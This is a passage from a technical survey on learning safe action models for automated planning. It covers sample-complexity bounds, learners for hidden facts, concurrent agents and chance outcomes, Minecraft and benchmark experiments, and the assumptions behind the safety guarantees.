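
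The 2026 test by Jewett and colleagues supports the view that planning is a separate obstacle in some domains. They gave Conditional-SAM only 100 recorded actions per domain, about as many as two Miconic plans contain, and set n to 3 throughout. In Nurikabe, the learned model allowed every possible action in the test data and predicted every effect, yet the planner solved none of the problems. In their main text, Jewett and colleagues blame a lack of data, but in the appendix they report that complex learned preconditions often made the planner time out. The perfect recall in Nurikabe favours the second explanation.

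In Citycar, lack of data clearly mattered too. The learned model allowed 98.7% of the possible actions but predicted none of their effects. One important effect occurs only when someone demolishes a road with a car on it, which rarely happens in the records. In the test, 0.1% of the cases the model allowed were impossible, so either the domain violated one of the learner's assumptions or a program had an error.

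Jewett and colleagues also compared two versions of the same Citycar model, one with as few preconditions as possible and one with the extra preconditions a safe learner adds. The planner solved some problems with the first version that it could not solve in time with the second.

Their own learner, OHCAM, starts with the simplest explanation of each effect and adds conditions only when the data contradict it. With 100 actions that it chose, it solved 96% of the Nurikabe problems and 70% of the Citycar problems. In Nurikabe, Conditional-SAM considered about 637,000 possible effects with n set to 3. OHCAM considered fewer than Conditional-SAM does with n set to 1, although it found an effect with three conditions. But OHCAM has no safety guarantee, and it learns by trying actions that may fail.

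## Hidden facts, several agents and chance

The results so far require complete records of a single agent whose actions have fixed outcomes. In practice, these conditions often don't hold. A sensor may miss some facts, several agents may act between one snapshot and the next, or an action may work only some of the time. Researchers have extended SAM, the safe learner for lists of facts, to all three settings, but the extensions need further assumptions and usually more examples.

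### Facts missing from the records

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, study trajectories in which some facts are missing from some states. The recorded facts are correct, and every action is recorded. If a fact never appears, a safe learner cannot allow any action. For example, if the delivery records never mention whether the truck's doors are locked, driving might require locked doors, unlocked doors or neither. Whether the doors are locked or unlocked on the next trip, driving may require the opposite, so the learner cannot allow it.

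Their simpler learner, PI-SAM, uses SAM's rules but applies them to a fact only where a record shows that fact both before and after the action. It needs the value afterwards because the action may have effects it doesn't know about. Suppose a record shows that the truck's headlights were off before a drive but doesn't show them afterwards. This is enough to show that driving doesn't require headlights. But if the learner dropped "headlights on" from the preconditions, its model would allow driving with the headlights off and predict that they stay off, although driving might switch them on. PI-SAM therefore keeps the condition until a record shows the headlights off before a drive and also shows their state afterwards.

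To bound the number of trajectories, Le and colleagues assume η-bounded concealment, a condition they adapted from Loizos Michael's work on missing data. Whenever an agent takes an action that does not require some literal, and that literal is false, the corresponding fact must be visible in the record both before and after the action with probability at least η. In *Learning from Partial Observations*, Michael assumes that a random process masks parts of each example, and shows that rules consistent with the visible values also recover the hidden ones to a certain accuracy. A safe learner needs a stronger guarantee, because its model must never be wrong about when an action is possible.

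With |A| actions and |F| facts, the following number of trajectories is always enough for PI-SAM:

m ≥ (2 ln 3 · |A||F| + ln(1/δ)) / (εη)

This is SAM's bound divided by η. A trajectory that would expose a bad model with probability ε now exposes it with probability εη, because the fact that would reveal the error may be hidden. The rest of the union-bound argument stays the same.

Suppose that each fact is hidden in each state with probability 0.3, independently. The probability that a fact is visible both before and after an action is then 0.7 × 0.7, so η = 0.49. The paper squares the masking probability instead, which gives 0.09, but that is the probability that the fact is hidden both times. For 5 actions, 10 facts and ε = δ = 5%, the bound rises from 2,258 trajectories to 4,607. If facts are hidden 90% of the time, η is 0.01 and the bound is 225,714.

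Experiments support this dependence on η. Le and colleagues counted how many transitions their learners needed to get all the preconditions right.

| Domain | All facts visible (SAM) | Facts visible 30% of the time (PI-SAM) | Facts visible 10% of the time (PI-SAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 95 |
| N-puzzle | 1 | 9 | 92 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 355 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 476 |
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 563 |

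The paper calls 30% and 10% masking probabilities, but it also lists full observation as 100%, so they must be the chances that a fact is visible. Squaring them gives η = 0.09 and η = 0.01, so the theory predicts about 11 and 100 times as many transitions as with full observation. The measured increases are 9 to 11 times and 89 to 95 times. The bound therefore predicts the relative increase from hidden facts well, even though its absolute numbers are far too high for these domains.

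### Combining evidence from several records

PI-SAM ignores much of what the records contain. For example, three records of an action might each show a certain fact only once. In the first, the fact is false before the action, so the action does not require it to be true. In the second, it is false afterwards, so the action does not make it true. In the third, it is true afterwards, so the action does not make it false. PI-SAM learns nothing about the fact from these records, because no single record shows it both before and after the action.

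Le and colleagues' other learner, EPI-SAM, draws such conclusions. To test whether an action requires a literal, it assumes that the literal was true every time an agent took the action, and removes the literal from the action's preconditions if that contradicts the records. It also handles gaps that span several actions. If a fact was false before two consecutive actions, hidden between them and true at the end, at least one of the actions must have made it true.

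An ordinary action model cannot express "at least one of these two", so EPI-SAM produces a conformant planning problem instead. Conformant planning looks for one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal under every remaining possibility. For example, performing both actions in the recorded order makes the fact true no matter which of them is responsible. Le and colleagues prove that no safe algorithm can solve a problem that EPI-SAM's formulation leaves unsolvable. However, conformant planning is generally harder than ordinary planning.

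EPI-SAM's advantage over PI-SAM depends on the pattern of missing facts. If a camera captured only every other state, no record would show a fact both before and after an action. PI-SAM would then learn nothing, while EPI-SAM could still combine the records. When facts are missing at random, the advantage is small. Le and colleagues measured it using EPI-SAM*, a simplified version that returns an ordinary model without the safety guarantee. They compared EPI-SAM* with PI-SAM and with FAMA, which guarantees only consistency with the data, on ten competition domains. They stopped adding trajectories when FAMA's results began to decline or it reached its 60-second limit.

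The table covers the five domains in which at least one learner had a semantic recall below 1 when facts were visible 30% of the time. Precision is the share of the cases the model allows in which the action is really possible.

| Domain | Trajectories | Precision, FAMA | Recall, FAMA | Recall, PI-SAM | Recall, EPI-SAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Depot | 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
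| Floortile | 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Parking | 6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Transport | 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

PI-SAM had perfect precision everywhere, and its recall was never below FAMA's, so safety had no drawback in this test. With facts visible only 10% of the time, PI-SAM's recall was 0.02 to 0.06 below FAMA's in Blocks, Ferry and Parking. The 10% figures are less reliable, however, because they include perfect recall in Hanoi after one trajectory of about 31 moves, when the transition count above implies that 95 are needed. N-puzzle, Gripper and Sokoban show the same discrepancy. All these values come from three test trajectories per domain, and the researchers did not report how many problems a planner could solve with the models.

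### Learning without seeing any state

Other researchers have learned correct models from action sequences alone, which seems to contradict the example of the truck's doors. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) builds on SIFT, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers that learns this way. SIFT assumes that no action ever makes a fact true that is already true, or false that is already false. A hidden fact such as "truck at B" must then alternate between true and false. A drive to B makes it true, and only a drive away from B can make it false again. SIFT generates many possible hidden facts that alternate like this and keeps those that fit every recorded sequence.

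The assumption ties an action's preconditions to its effects, which substitutes for observation. The learned model is equivalent to the real one if the sequences are varied enough. The theorem does not cover smaller collections, whereas PI-SAM's model is safe after any number of records.

Gösgens and colleagues also identify which facts a learner must see when the records describe actions less fully. In a sliding-tile puzzle whose records list moves only as "left" or "up", the learner must always see where the blank is and have some information about the tiles' positions. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts from images and fits an action model and an image recogniser together by maximum likelihood. This selects the model that makes the data most probable, but that model may still allow impossible actions.

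### Several agents acting at once

When several agents act together, even complete records may not show which of them caused an effect. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop. Between two snapshots of the shop's data, one customer buys an item, another browses it, and the fact "item browsed" becomes true. Either action, or both, could have caused the change. The customers need not act at the same instant, because snapshots taken at fixed intervals make all actions within an interval look simultaneous.

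MA-SAM requires a record of which agent performed each action. It also assumes that simultaneous actions do not interfere, so their joint result is their separate effects combined. It applies SAM's rules to every action that involves the relevant objects. The rules for excluding preconditions and effects carry over unchanged, but when a literal changes from false to true, this shows only that at least one of these actions produces it.

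A later record might show a customer buying an item while nobody browses it, and "item browsed" remaining false. This would rule out buying as the cause, leaving browsing. If the cause remains unclear, MA-SAM leaves both actions out of its model.

More data can make MA-SAM's model worse. In Blocks, the model learned from 45 joint actions allowed an agent to stack a block only if an extra fact was true. In one of the next five joint actions, the fact was false at first and became true while one agent stacked a block and another took the action that switches the fact on. The researchers knew which action had this effect, but the learner did not. MA-SAM deleted the precondition, could not tell which action had changed the fact, and so dropped stacking altogether. The share of test problems solved fell to zero. PI-SAM's method of keeping a precondition until the effect is settled would have avoided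 this loss, because an action that requires a fact to be true cannot be the one that makes it true.

### The cost of not knowing who did it

Mordoch and colleagues prove a lower bound for every safe learner in this setting. Suppose there are k agents with N actions each and |F| facts, and that at most κ agents act at the same time. If C(k, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ agents out of k, then in the worst case, up to a constant factor, a safe learner needs at least

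(|F| · N^κ · C(k, κ) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

trajectories. The product N^κ · C(k, κ) counts the possible teams of simultaneous actions. With four agents and five actions each, there are 20 possibilities when agents act one at a time, 150 when two act together and 625 when all four do.

The proof uses a world in which every action raises every flag in a set. Most problems have an empty goal. In each of the others, one flag starts down, and the goal is to have all the flags up using one particular team of actions and no others. If no record shows exactly this team raising exactly this flag, the team might be unable to raise it, because in every other record that starts with the flag down, some action outside the team could have raised it. A safe learner therefore cannot rely on the team, and the problem remains unsolved.

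For a single agent, the bound is proportional to the number of actions times the number of facts, and so is the number of trajectories that is always enough for SAM. Therefore, no safe learner can improve on SAM by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

MA-SAM does not always reach the bound for several agents. If two actions always occur together and a fact always becomes true when they do, MA-SAM cannot determine which action is responsible from any number of trajectories, so it never allows either. Treating every team of actions as one large action would let SAM learn with a finite bound. But the number of teams grows exponentially with the number of agents, and SAM would learn nothing about what either of two agents can do alone from a record of them acting together.

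MA-SAM+ combines the two approaches. It learns separate actions where the records are enough to determine their effects. Where they are not, it adds macro actions, each of which stands for several simultaneous actions. In the shop, a macro action for buying and browsing the same item together can safely list "item browsed" as an effect. If an action outside the macro action might also be responsible for an effect, MA-SAM+ requires that fact to be true beforehand, so that it doesn't matter which action causes it. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

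### Tests with added concurrency

Mordoch and colleagues used seven domains from a competition for multi-agent planners and a new one based on the cooking game Overcooked. Even after they merged compatible steps in the example plans, only one agent acted in 76% to 98% of the steps. To make agents act together more often, they inserted dummy actions, which only switch an extra fact on or off, into random steps with a probability of 65%, and added this fact to some of the goals. This reduced the share of steps with a single agent to between 10% and 34%. The baseline, SAM, learned only from the single-agent steps.

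The table shows semantic recall along correct plans for the test problems, at the largest training size listed for each domain.

| Domain | Recorded steps | Recall, MA-SAM | Recall, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 100 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Driverlog | 80 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Overcooked | 800 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Depots | 30 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Blocks | 70 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
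| Satellite | 70 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Sokoban | 95 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

SAM solved no test problems in Blocks, Satellite or Sokoban, while both new learners solved many. Macro actions sometimes made a large difference early on. In Depots, after 10 recorded steps, MA-SAM solved none of the problems and MA-SAM+ solved 73%. In Rovers, both solved fewer than 40% of the problems despite the high recall. Nearly every goal there requires sending data, and the actions for this have up to six parameters, so their learned versions can have many superfluous preconditions.

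Much of the advantage over SAM comes from the dummy actions. In a separate Rovers experiment without them, only one agent acted in 79% to 94% of the steps, so SAM lost little by ignoring the other steps. MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ performed about equally and beat SAM mainly with four agents. With 16 agents, none of the learners solved any test problems. The researchers attribute the decline partly to planning, since every extra agent gives the planner more actions to choose from.

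### Actions that work only some of the time

A robot's grip may slip, so the same action in the same state sometimes loads a package and sometimes doesn't. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, extend SAM to such cases with a learner called SAM+. The rule for deleting preconditions still holds, because every recorded action was possible whatever its outcome, but the "not an effect" rule fails. When outcomes are fixed, one record in which the package is off the truck both before and after an action proves that the action does not load it. When outcomes are random, the grip may have slipped that time, and no number of records can prove that an action never has a given rare effect.

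SAM+ therefore gives each possible effect a range of probabilities. For an action and a literal, n is the number of records in which the literal was false before the action, and δ′ is the tolerated chance that the range misses the true probability. The table gives the formulas, with examples for a model with 5 actions and 10 facts. Such a model has 100 ranges, one for each pair of action and literal, so setting δ′ to 0.05% keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5%.

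| How often the literal became true | Range | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n | 0 to 7.6% | 0 to 0.08% |
| In 80% of the records | 0.8 ± √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) | 60% to 100% | 78% to 82% |
| Always | 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1 | 92.4% to 100% | 99.92% to 100% |

The planner then looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible state. It rates each policy by its lowest success rate across all probabilities within the ranges, and picks the one with the highest guaranteed rate.

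SAM+ keeps part of the original safety guarantee, in that it never allows an impossible action, however few records it has. Its predictions about results are weaker, because all the ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − δ rather than with certainty. δ therefore now limits a safety risk as well as a completeness risk. Even when all the ranges are correct, a policy with a guaranteed success rate of 90% may still fail one time in ten.

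### A bound that is polynomial but enormous

Completeness changes too, because in a world of chance no policy may succeed every time. The records can include attempts that missed their goal. If the policies that produced them succeed with probability p, SAM+ should make it possible to succeed with probability at least p − ε. Juba and Stern prove that it does, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, given

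m ≥ 4096 · |A|²|F|³L² · ln(4|A||F|/δ) / ((1 − ε)⁴ε⁴)

trajectories, where L is the average number of steps. With 5 actions, 10 facts, 10 steps and ε = δ = 5%, this comes to about 17 quadrillion, compared with 2,258 for SAM.

Some increase is unavoidable because the number of records needed to estimate a probability is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error, and errors accumulate over the steps of a policy. The rest may be largely due to a loose proof. Juba and Stern report no experiments, so it is unknown how many trajectories SAM+ needs in ordinary domains.

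Many planners accept only single probabilities, not ranges. SAM+ can support them by using the midpoint of each range and forbidding an action wherever the range is still too wide. This weakens the guarantee again, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted success rate of any policy up to a chosen length is at most 1 + ε times the real one. When this bound holds with ε = 5%, a policy with a predicted success rate of 90% succeeds at least 85.7% of the time.

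All these results assume that the effects of an action occur independently. Without a restriction like this, a model with 10 facts would need over a million probabilities for each action, because each of the 1,024 states could lead to any of them. But independence is often unrealistic. If a truck may break down before leaving A, then "truck at B" and "truck no longer at A" either both come true or both fail to. A model with independent effects would give some probability to the truck being in two places at once.

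Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, replace independence with the assumption that each action has only a few possible outcomes, each of which may change any number of facts. The drive has two outcomes, arriving and breaking down. Many benchmark domains fit this assumption. The number of trajectories their algorithm needs is again polynomial, as long as the number of outcomes per action is below a fixed limit.

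## Why ordinary domains need far fewer examples than the bounds say

For a model with 100 literals, the bound for SAM is 2,258 trajectories at ε = δ = 5%, yet SAM recovered the real models of twelve competition domains from one or two trajectories each. Several features of ordinary domains explain this gap, though some may partly reflect how researchers chose the domains.

### One state tests every literal

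The bound requires enough examples to exclude every bad model among 3^L candidates, but SAM can rule out many candidates with a single example. For every fact, a state contains either the fact or its negation, so the first recorded use of an action removes exactly half of the literals from its list of preconditions. Each later use tests all the remaining literals together.

Suppose that each use of an action contradicts any given superfluous precondition with probability p. If there are L literals, the expected number of superfluous preconditions left after m uses is at most

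L(1 − p)^m ≤ L · e^(−pm)

The right-hand side falls to 1 at m = ln(L)/p, which is about 9 uses for L = 100 and p = 0.5. After 11 uses, the chance that any superfluous precondition remains is below 5%. L counts the literals of all the actions together, so each action needs 11 uses. Five actions therefore need 55 transitions, or six ten-step plans if the plans use the actions equally often.

The facts can depend on one another, because expected numbers add up whether or not they are independent. But the uses must vary, since loading the same package at the same place ten times teaches the learner no more than loading it once.

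The formula comes fairly close in Blocks, where L is 64. With p = 0.5, it gives about 8 uses of each of the four actions, or 33 transitions in total, and SAM needed 42 in the problems with 14 blocks. The match is partly luck, because the facts in Blocks do not behave like fair coins.

The number of uses needed here depends heavily on p and only slightly on the size of the model. Doubling L adds between one and two uses. If only 1% of uses contradict each superfluous precondition, the number needed rises from 9 to about 460.

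### A lifted action involves few variables

A lifted action can depend only on facts and numbers that fit its parameters. Mordoch and colleagues list them for the Farmland action "move-slow", whose two parameters are the farm a worker leaves and the farm the worker goes to. Only three numbers and two facts fit: the first farm is adjacent to the second, and the second is adjacent to the first. A full state with ten farms contains 11 numbers and 90 adjacency facts.

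This reduction is especially useful for numeric conditions. A convex hull needs at least 0.95 × 2^d points to fill 95% of a ball in d dimensions, which means at least 8 points for a condition on three numbers and 1,946 for a condition on eleven.

Lifting also provides more examples of each action, because one plan may use the same lifted action many times. In the Driverlog problems that Mordoch and colleagues used to test NOAM, a 2026 learner that gathers its own records by acting, a problem has 11,964 grounded actions on average, all of them instances of the lifted model's six actions.

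### One plan per problem is enough

The learned model solves a problem if it allows any one of the plans that reach the goal. Suppose a problem has ten such plans and the model allows each with a probability of 30%. If these chances were independent, the model would allow at least one plan with a probability of 97%. Real plans share steps, so the actual probability is lower, but a model can still forbid most possible plans without failing on many problems.

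The NOAM study measured semantic recall and problem solving on the same models. It used N-SAM* to learn the safe models, with 80 practice problems per domain. NOAM explored further when planning failed on a practice problem, so the models were learned from more data than 80 plans.

| Domain | Semantic recall | Solved | Declared unsolvable | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0.79 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
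| Sword (Minecraft) | 0.22 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Farmland | 0.41 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| Pogo (Minecraft) | 0.36 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Depots | 0.24 | 71% | 2% | 27% |
| Sailing | 0.73 | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Driverlog | 0.52 | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| Rovers | 0.68 | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Satellite | 0.07 | 24% | 15% | 61% |

(In Farmland, the plans for the other 4% of problems missed a numeric goal because of rounding.)

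In the Sword task, the model forbids almost four fifths of the possible cases but still solves 96% of the problems. This is partly because the recall measurement covers random actions as well as correct plans, so it includes many situations that would not arise in a sensible plan.

The sample bounds assume a planner with unlimited time, so the "declared unsolvable" column is the closest to the quantity they bound. Its values are at most 4% in six of the nine domains. The true figures may be higher in domains with many timeouts, because some of the problems that timed out may also have no plan under the learned model.

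### Superfluous conditions that are always true

The Sword task also shows how an unnecessary precondition can be harmless. To make a wooden sword, the player turns wood into planks, turns some of the planks into sticks, and then combines two planks and one stick. Making sticks adds four to the player's supply. In NOAM's practice runs, the player never had any sticks before making them, so the learned effect was to set the number of sticks to four. The safe model therefore allows the action only when the player has none, which doesn't prevent the player from making a sword because it takes only one stick.

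This condition causes no problem in the Sword task. Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning* (2025) that the problem generator never gives the player sticks at the start. A sword takes only one stick. But the condition would be a serious obstacle in the Pogo task, because making a pogo stick takes five sticks, and a player who starts with none normally has to make a second batch while some of the first is left.

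When new problems resemble the old ones, a simple calculation limits the harm. If a superfluous precondition blocks a share q of problems, it survives m examples with probability (1 − q)^m, so its expected cost is

q(1 − q)^m

This is at most about 1/(e·m) for any q, or 0.6% of problems after 60 examples. The limit is low because the learner soon drops a condition that would block many plans, so a condition that it keeps for a long time probably blocks few.

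### Hard distributions consist of many rare cases

A learner can still do badly if there are many such conditions. Suppose there are 50, each blocking its own rare kind of problem, and each kind makes up a share q of all problems. The expected share of new problems that the model cannot solve is then 50 times what it would be with one condition.

| Examples | Unsolved if q = 1% | Unsolved if q = 0.1% | Unsolved if q = 0.01% | Worst q for this number of examples |
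|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 18.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For any fixed q, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. The last column falls only tenfold for each tenfold increase in examples, because the worst q changes from row to row. The values in that column apply when an adversary chooses the mix of problems after learning how many examples the learner will get.

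The lower bound for conditional effects uses the same construction, with thousands of equally rare combinations instead of 50 kinds of problem. A typical problem generator does not produce such a mix. The Minecraft generator randomizes the player's position, the number and locations of the trees, and the inventory's contents. Most irrelevant facts therefore change from one problem to the next, which keeps p high.

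### Three learning rates for a fixed distribution

A user normally faces one mix of problems and can collect more examples from it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues developed a general theory of learning for this situation in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). They point out that an ordinary learning curve, which plots error against the number of examples, comes from a single source of data. To observe the rate in a worst-case bound, researchers would have to measure the curve for many sources and keep only the worst error at each sample size.

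In their definition, a class of rules is learnable at rate R if some algorithm satisfies the following for every distribution that fits the class:

expected error after m examples ≤ C · R(c·m)

The constants C and c may depend on the distribution. This is the difference from a uniform rate, where the same constants have to work for all distributions. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivially small classes, only three cases are possible:

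- The best rate is exponential, e^(−m). Every finite class belongs here, and so do minimum fuel levels in whole litres.
- The best rate is linear, 1/m. An example is a minimum fuel level that can be any real number.
- The error still goes to zero for every distribution, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. This happens if the class contains every possible rule.

The boundary between exponential and linear rates depends on a tree of questions about whether the action is possible at a given fuel level, where each question may depend on the earlier answers. If the tree can go on forever, with every finite series of answers matching some rule in the class, exponential rates are impossible. This happens with exact fuel levels, because there is always another value to ask about between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". If fuel is measured in whole litres, a single "yes" at 40 litres leaves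 only finitely many possible minimums, so the questions run out.

Fixing the distribution can make a very large difference. Bousquet and colleagues describe a class that no algorithm can learn with uniform constants, although its universal rate is exponential. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three rates to problems with more than two possible answers, and offers the result as a justification for the exponential rates observed in practice.

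The theory explains why a learning curve can fall much faster than the worst-case bound, but a user can't use it to predict that 60 trajectories will be enough, because C and c depend on a distribution the user doesn't know.

### What changes when the learner may never err

These theorems do not cover safe learners specifically, because Bousquet and colleagues count a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" equally as errors and allow their algorithms to make both.

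Their argument for finite classes still applies to SAM. It uses the same union bound that gives SAM's sample complexity, but replaces ε with r, the smallest nonzero error rate of any rule in the class. Because r is constant for a fixed mix of problems, the share of problems that SAM's model cannot solve falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

An exponential rate may still take a long time to show. In one version of the hard world for conditional effects, 4,800 equally likely combinations together make up 20% of problems, so each combination appears on average once in 24,000 trajectories. The curve stays almost flat for thousands of trajectories before it drops.

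With numeric conditions, the ban on errors can prevent learning altogether. In the theory of Bousquet and colleagues, some algorithm's error goes to zero for every fixed distribution. But a safe learner of linear inequalities fails on the circle of examples, even though that distribution also stays fixed as the sample grows.

Even for an easy numeric condition, the error does not fall exponentially with more examples. Suppose an action has a single upper limit and the recorded values are spread evenly below it. The safe learner sets its limit at the largest value seen so far, which after m examples excludes on average a share 1/(m + 1) of new cases. Halving this share takes twice as many examples. By contrast, for facts with p = 0.5, one more use of the action halves the expected number of superfluous preconditions.

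### How researchers chose the test domains

Researchers usually test safe learners on domains that meet the learners' assumptions. Mordoch and colleagues list twelve benchmark domains with conditional effects and used six of them. For NOAM, the researchers used only domains with linear preconditions and effects and an available problem generator. They also removed every problem that neither of their two planners could solve with the real model. The 96% for the Sword task is therefore a share of the problems that at least one planner could solve with the real model.

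Juba and colleagues also limited their twelve domains to those in which each object fills a single parameter of an action. For other domains, their extended learner creates a separate version of an action for every subset of the effects that it cannot assign to a parameter. Ten such effects can produce 1,024 versions, so the results from the twelve domains may not hold in those other domains.

Choosing domains that meet the learners' assumptions does not by itself explain why so few examples were enough. The hard distributions in the lower-bound proofs also meet those assumptions, so such a domain can still take very long to learn. The small size of the benchmarks is a more likely source of bias. The nine domains in the NOAM study have between two and ten actions and at most six kinds of numeric variable, and all but Rovers have eight or fewer kinds of fact. Most were written to test planners,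 not to represent the range of domains where someone might need a learned model.

Another limitation is that the training and test problems come from the same generator, whereas a user's new problems may differ from the recorded ones. For instance, no test on problems from the Sword generator would detect the condition about sticks.

### Rovers and Nurikabe

Rovers is the clearest counterexample to the claim that typical domains are easy. NOAM's safe model had the third-highest recall of the nine there, yet planners declared 46% of the problems unsolvable. Most of the features that help elsewhere are weaker here. Rovers has many kinds of fact and large actions, which leave more literals to eliminate, and it offers few alternative plans if the learned model forbids sending data. Some superfluous conditions, such as the one about soil analysis, are also false for rovers that need to act.

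In Nurikabe, by contrast, the planner was probably the obstacle. The same may be true in Driverlog, where planners using NOAM's safe model ran out of time on 47% of problems. The share of problems solved with this model began to fall partway through training, and Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the model had become too complex for the planners.

### Minecraft with an expert

Benyamin and colleagues avoided competition domains because planners may be unintentionally tuned to them. They instead used the Sword and Pogo tasks, through an interface called Polycraft. These tasks still suit N-SAM because Polycraft gives the learner complete, exact states and its commands have fixed preconditions and effects. The researchers also wrote the problem generator themselves, and their expert was a planner with a handmade model.

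The experiments used 1,000 Pogo problems and 200 Sword problems for each of three map sizes, with 80% of them for training. N-SAM learned a model from the expert's trajectories, and a planner then used the model on the remaining problems. The main comparison was with behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to copy the expert's next action. Three other methods, two of them forms of reinforcement learning, never solved the tasks.

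The table shows the share of Pogo problems solved among those for which the expert needed at least 12 steps.

| Map | Behavioural cloning | N-SAM with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 78% | 95% |
| 10 × 10 | 34% | 96% |
| 15 × 15 | 13% | 91% |

Long problems are hard for a learner that only imitates, because crafting can't be undone. A planner can foresee that a player who turns all the planks into sticks can no longer make a pogo stick.

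These results used up to 800 trajectories, so they do not show that a few dozen are enough. In the Sword task, behavioural cloning solved more than 80% of the problems on every map size after 40 trajectories. N-SAM had not reached that level by then, but it had caught up by 100. N-SAM, which can't guess, needed more examples than behavioural cloning in this easier task but was far ahead in the harder one.

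N-SAM models trained on the smallest maps also did almost as well on larger maps as models trained there. A Pogo problem has 1,442 grounded actions on a 6 × 6 map and 51,527 on a 15 × 15 map, mostly because the player can jump from any cell to any other. The mix of problems does change, but the larger maps mainly add objects, which lifted models handle well. The inventories still ranged from zero to eight items. Larger inventories could have put the player outside the convex hull, where the model allows no actions.

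### Minecraft without an expert

In the same study, Benyamin and colleagues combined N-SAM with reinforcement learning in a method called RAMP. For each problem, RAMP first looks for a plan under the current safe model. If it finds none, it acts using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Successful runs improve the safe model, which then supplies plans or shortcuts as training examples for PPO. PPO may try actions that fail, so learning is no longer free of failures.

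Each method had 6,000 steps per Pogo problem, split into attempts of up to 1,500 steps, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The experiment also included two reduced versions of RAMP. One only removed loops from successful runs, and the other also used the safe model to find shortcuts but never ran the planner. The table gives the share of 50 Pogo problems that each method solved.

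| Map | PPO | Loops removed | Shortcuts from the safe model | Full RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 92% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| 10 × 10 | 86% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| 15 × 15 | 68% | 56% | 82% | 84% |

The learned model helped most on the biggest map, where adding its shortcuts raised the share from 56% to 82%. In the easier Sword task, removing loops produced nearly all of the improvement over PPO, so the action model added little. Some of RAMP's plans were about a hundred times shorter than those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

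*RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to three competition domains and another domain inspired by Minecraft. RAMP again solved more problems than PPO and found better plans.

Mordoch and colleagues compared PPO with NOAM's models on new Minecraft problems. PPO solved 61% of the Sword problems and 1% of the Pogo problems, while the safe model solved 96% and 81%. PPO probably did much worse than in the RAMP test because it had only 80 practice problems, with at most 100 successful steps on each, and then had to solve new ones.

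## Which conditions the safety guarantee rests on, and whether data can check them

Every plan that N-SAM and N-SAM* produced in the 2025 experiments worked, but the researchers had picked domains that meet the learners' assumptions. A user with a new domain doesn't know whether it meets them. The structural assumptions concern how actions work and how the records describe them, and a plan can fail if one of these assumptions is false. The distributional assumptions concern the mix of problems. If one is false, the model solves fewer problems, but its plans still work.

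| Condition | What it supports | What can happen without it | Can successful records refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions are plain lists of literals | safety | the model allows an impossible action | no |
| The region where a numeric action is possible is convex | safety | the hull includes states where the action fails | no |
| The recorded facts include everything that matters | safety | the model ignores an unknown precondition | not for preconditions |
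| The same action in the same state always has the same result | safety | the model predicts a wrong result | yes |
| Numeric effects are linear | safety | the model predicts wrong numbers | yes, given enough records |
| Antecedents of conditional effects have at most n literals | safety | the model misses a side effect | sometimes |
| The records contain no errors | safety | one misreading deletes a real precondition | sometimes |
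| Each object fills a single parameter of an action | safety of SAM | the learner cannot tell which parameter an effect belongs to | yes, at a glance |
| Calculations are exact | safety | a plan slightly oversteps a limit or misses a numeric goal | partly |
| New problems resemble the recorded ones | completeness | more problems go unsolved | no, only new problems can |

Bounded concealment, Le and colleagues' condition on missing facts, also matters only for completeness. Without it, PI-SAM may learn very little, but what it learns is still safe.

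The safety guarantee requires that the recorded facts include everything that matters, a condition that is easy to overlook. If the facts cover door locks, but no record shows whether a truck's doors were locked, the learner forbids driving. If locks are not listed among the facts, the learner's model allows driving with the doors unlocked, even if the truck only starts when they are locked. The records don't include the attempts that failed for this reason.

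### Models that fit every record and still fail

Suppose a door opens for anyone who has a key or knows the code. In one record, a person who has a key but doesn't know the code opens it. SAM then requires that a person have a key and not know the code, which is too strict but safe. In a second record, a person who knows the code but has no key opens the door. This contradicts both conditions, so SAM deletes them, and the model becomes unsafe because it now allows a person with neither the key nor the code to open the door.

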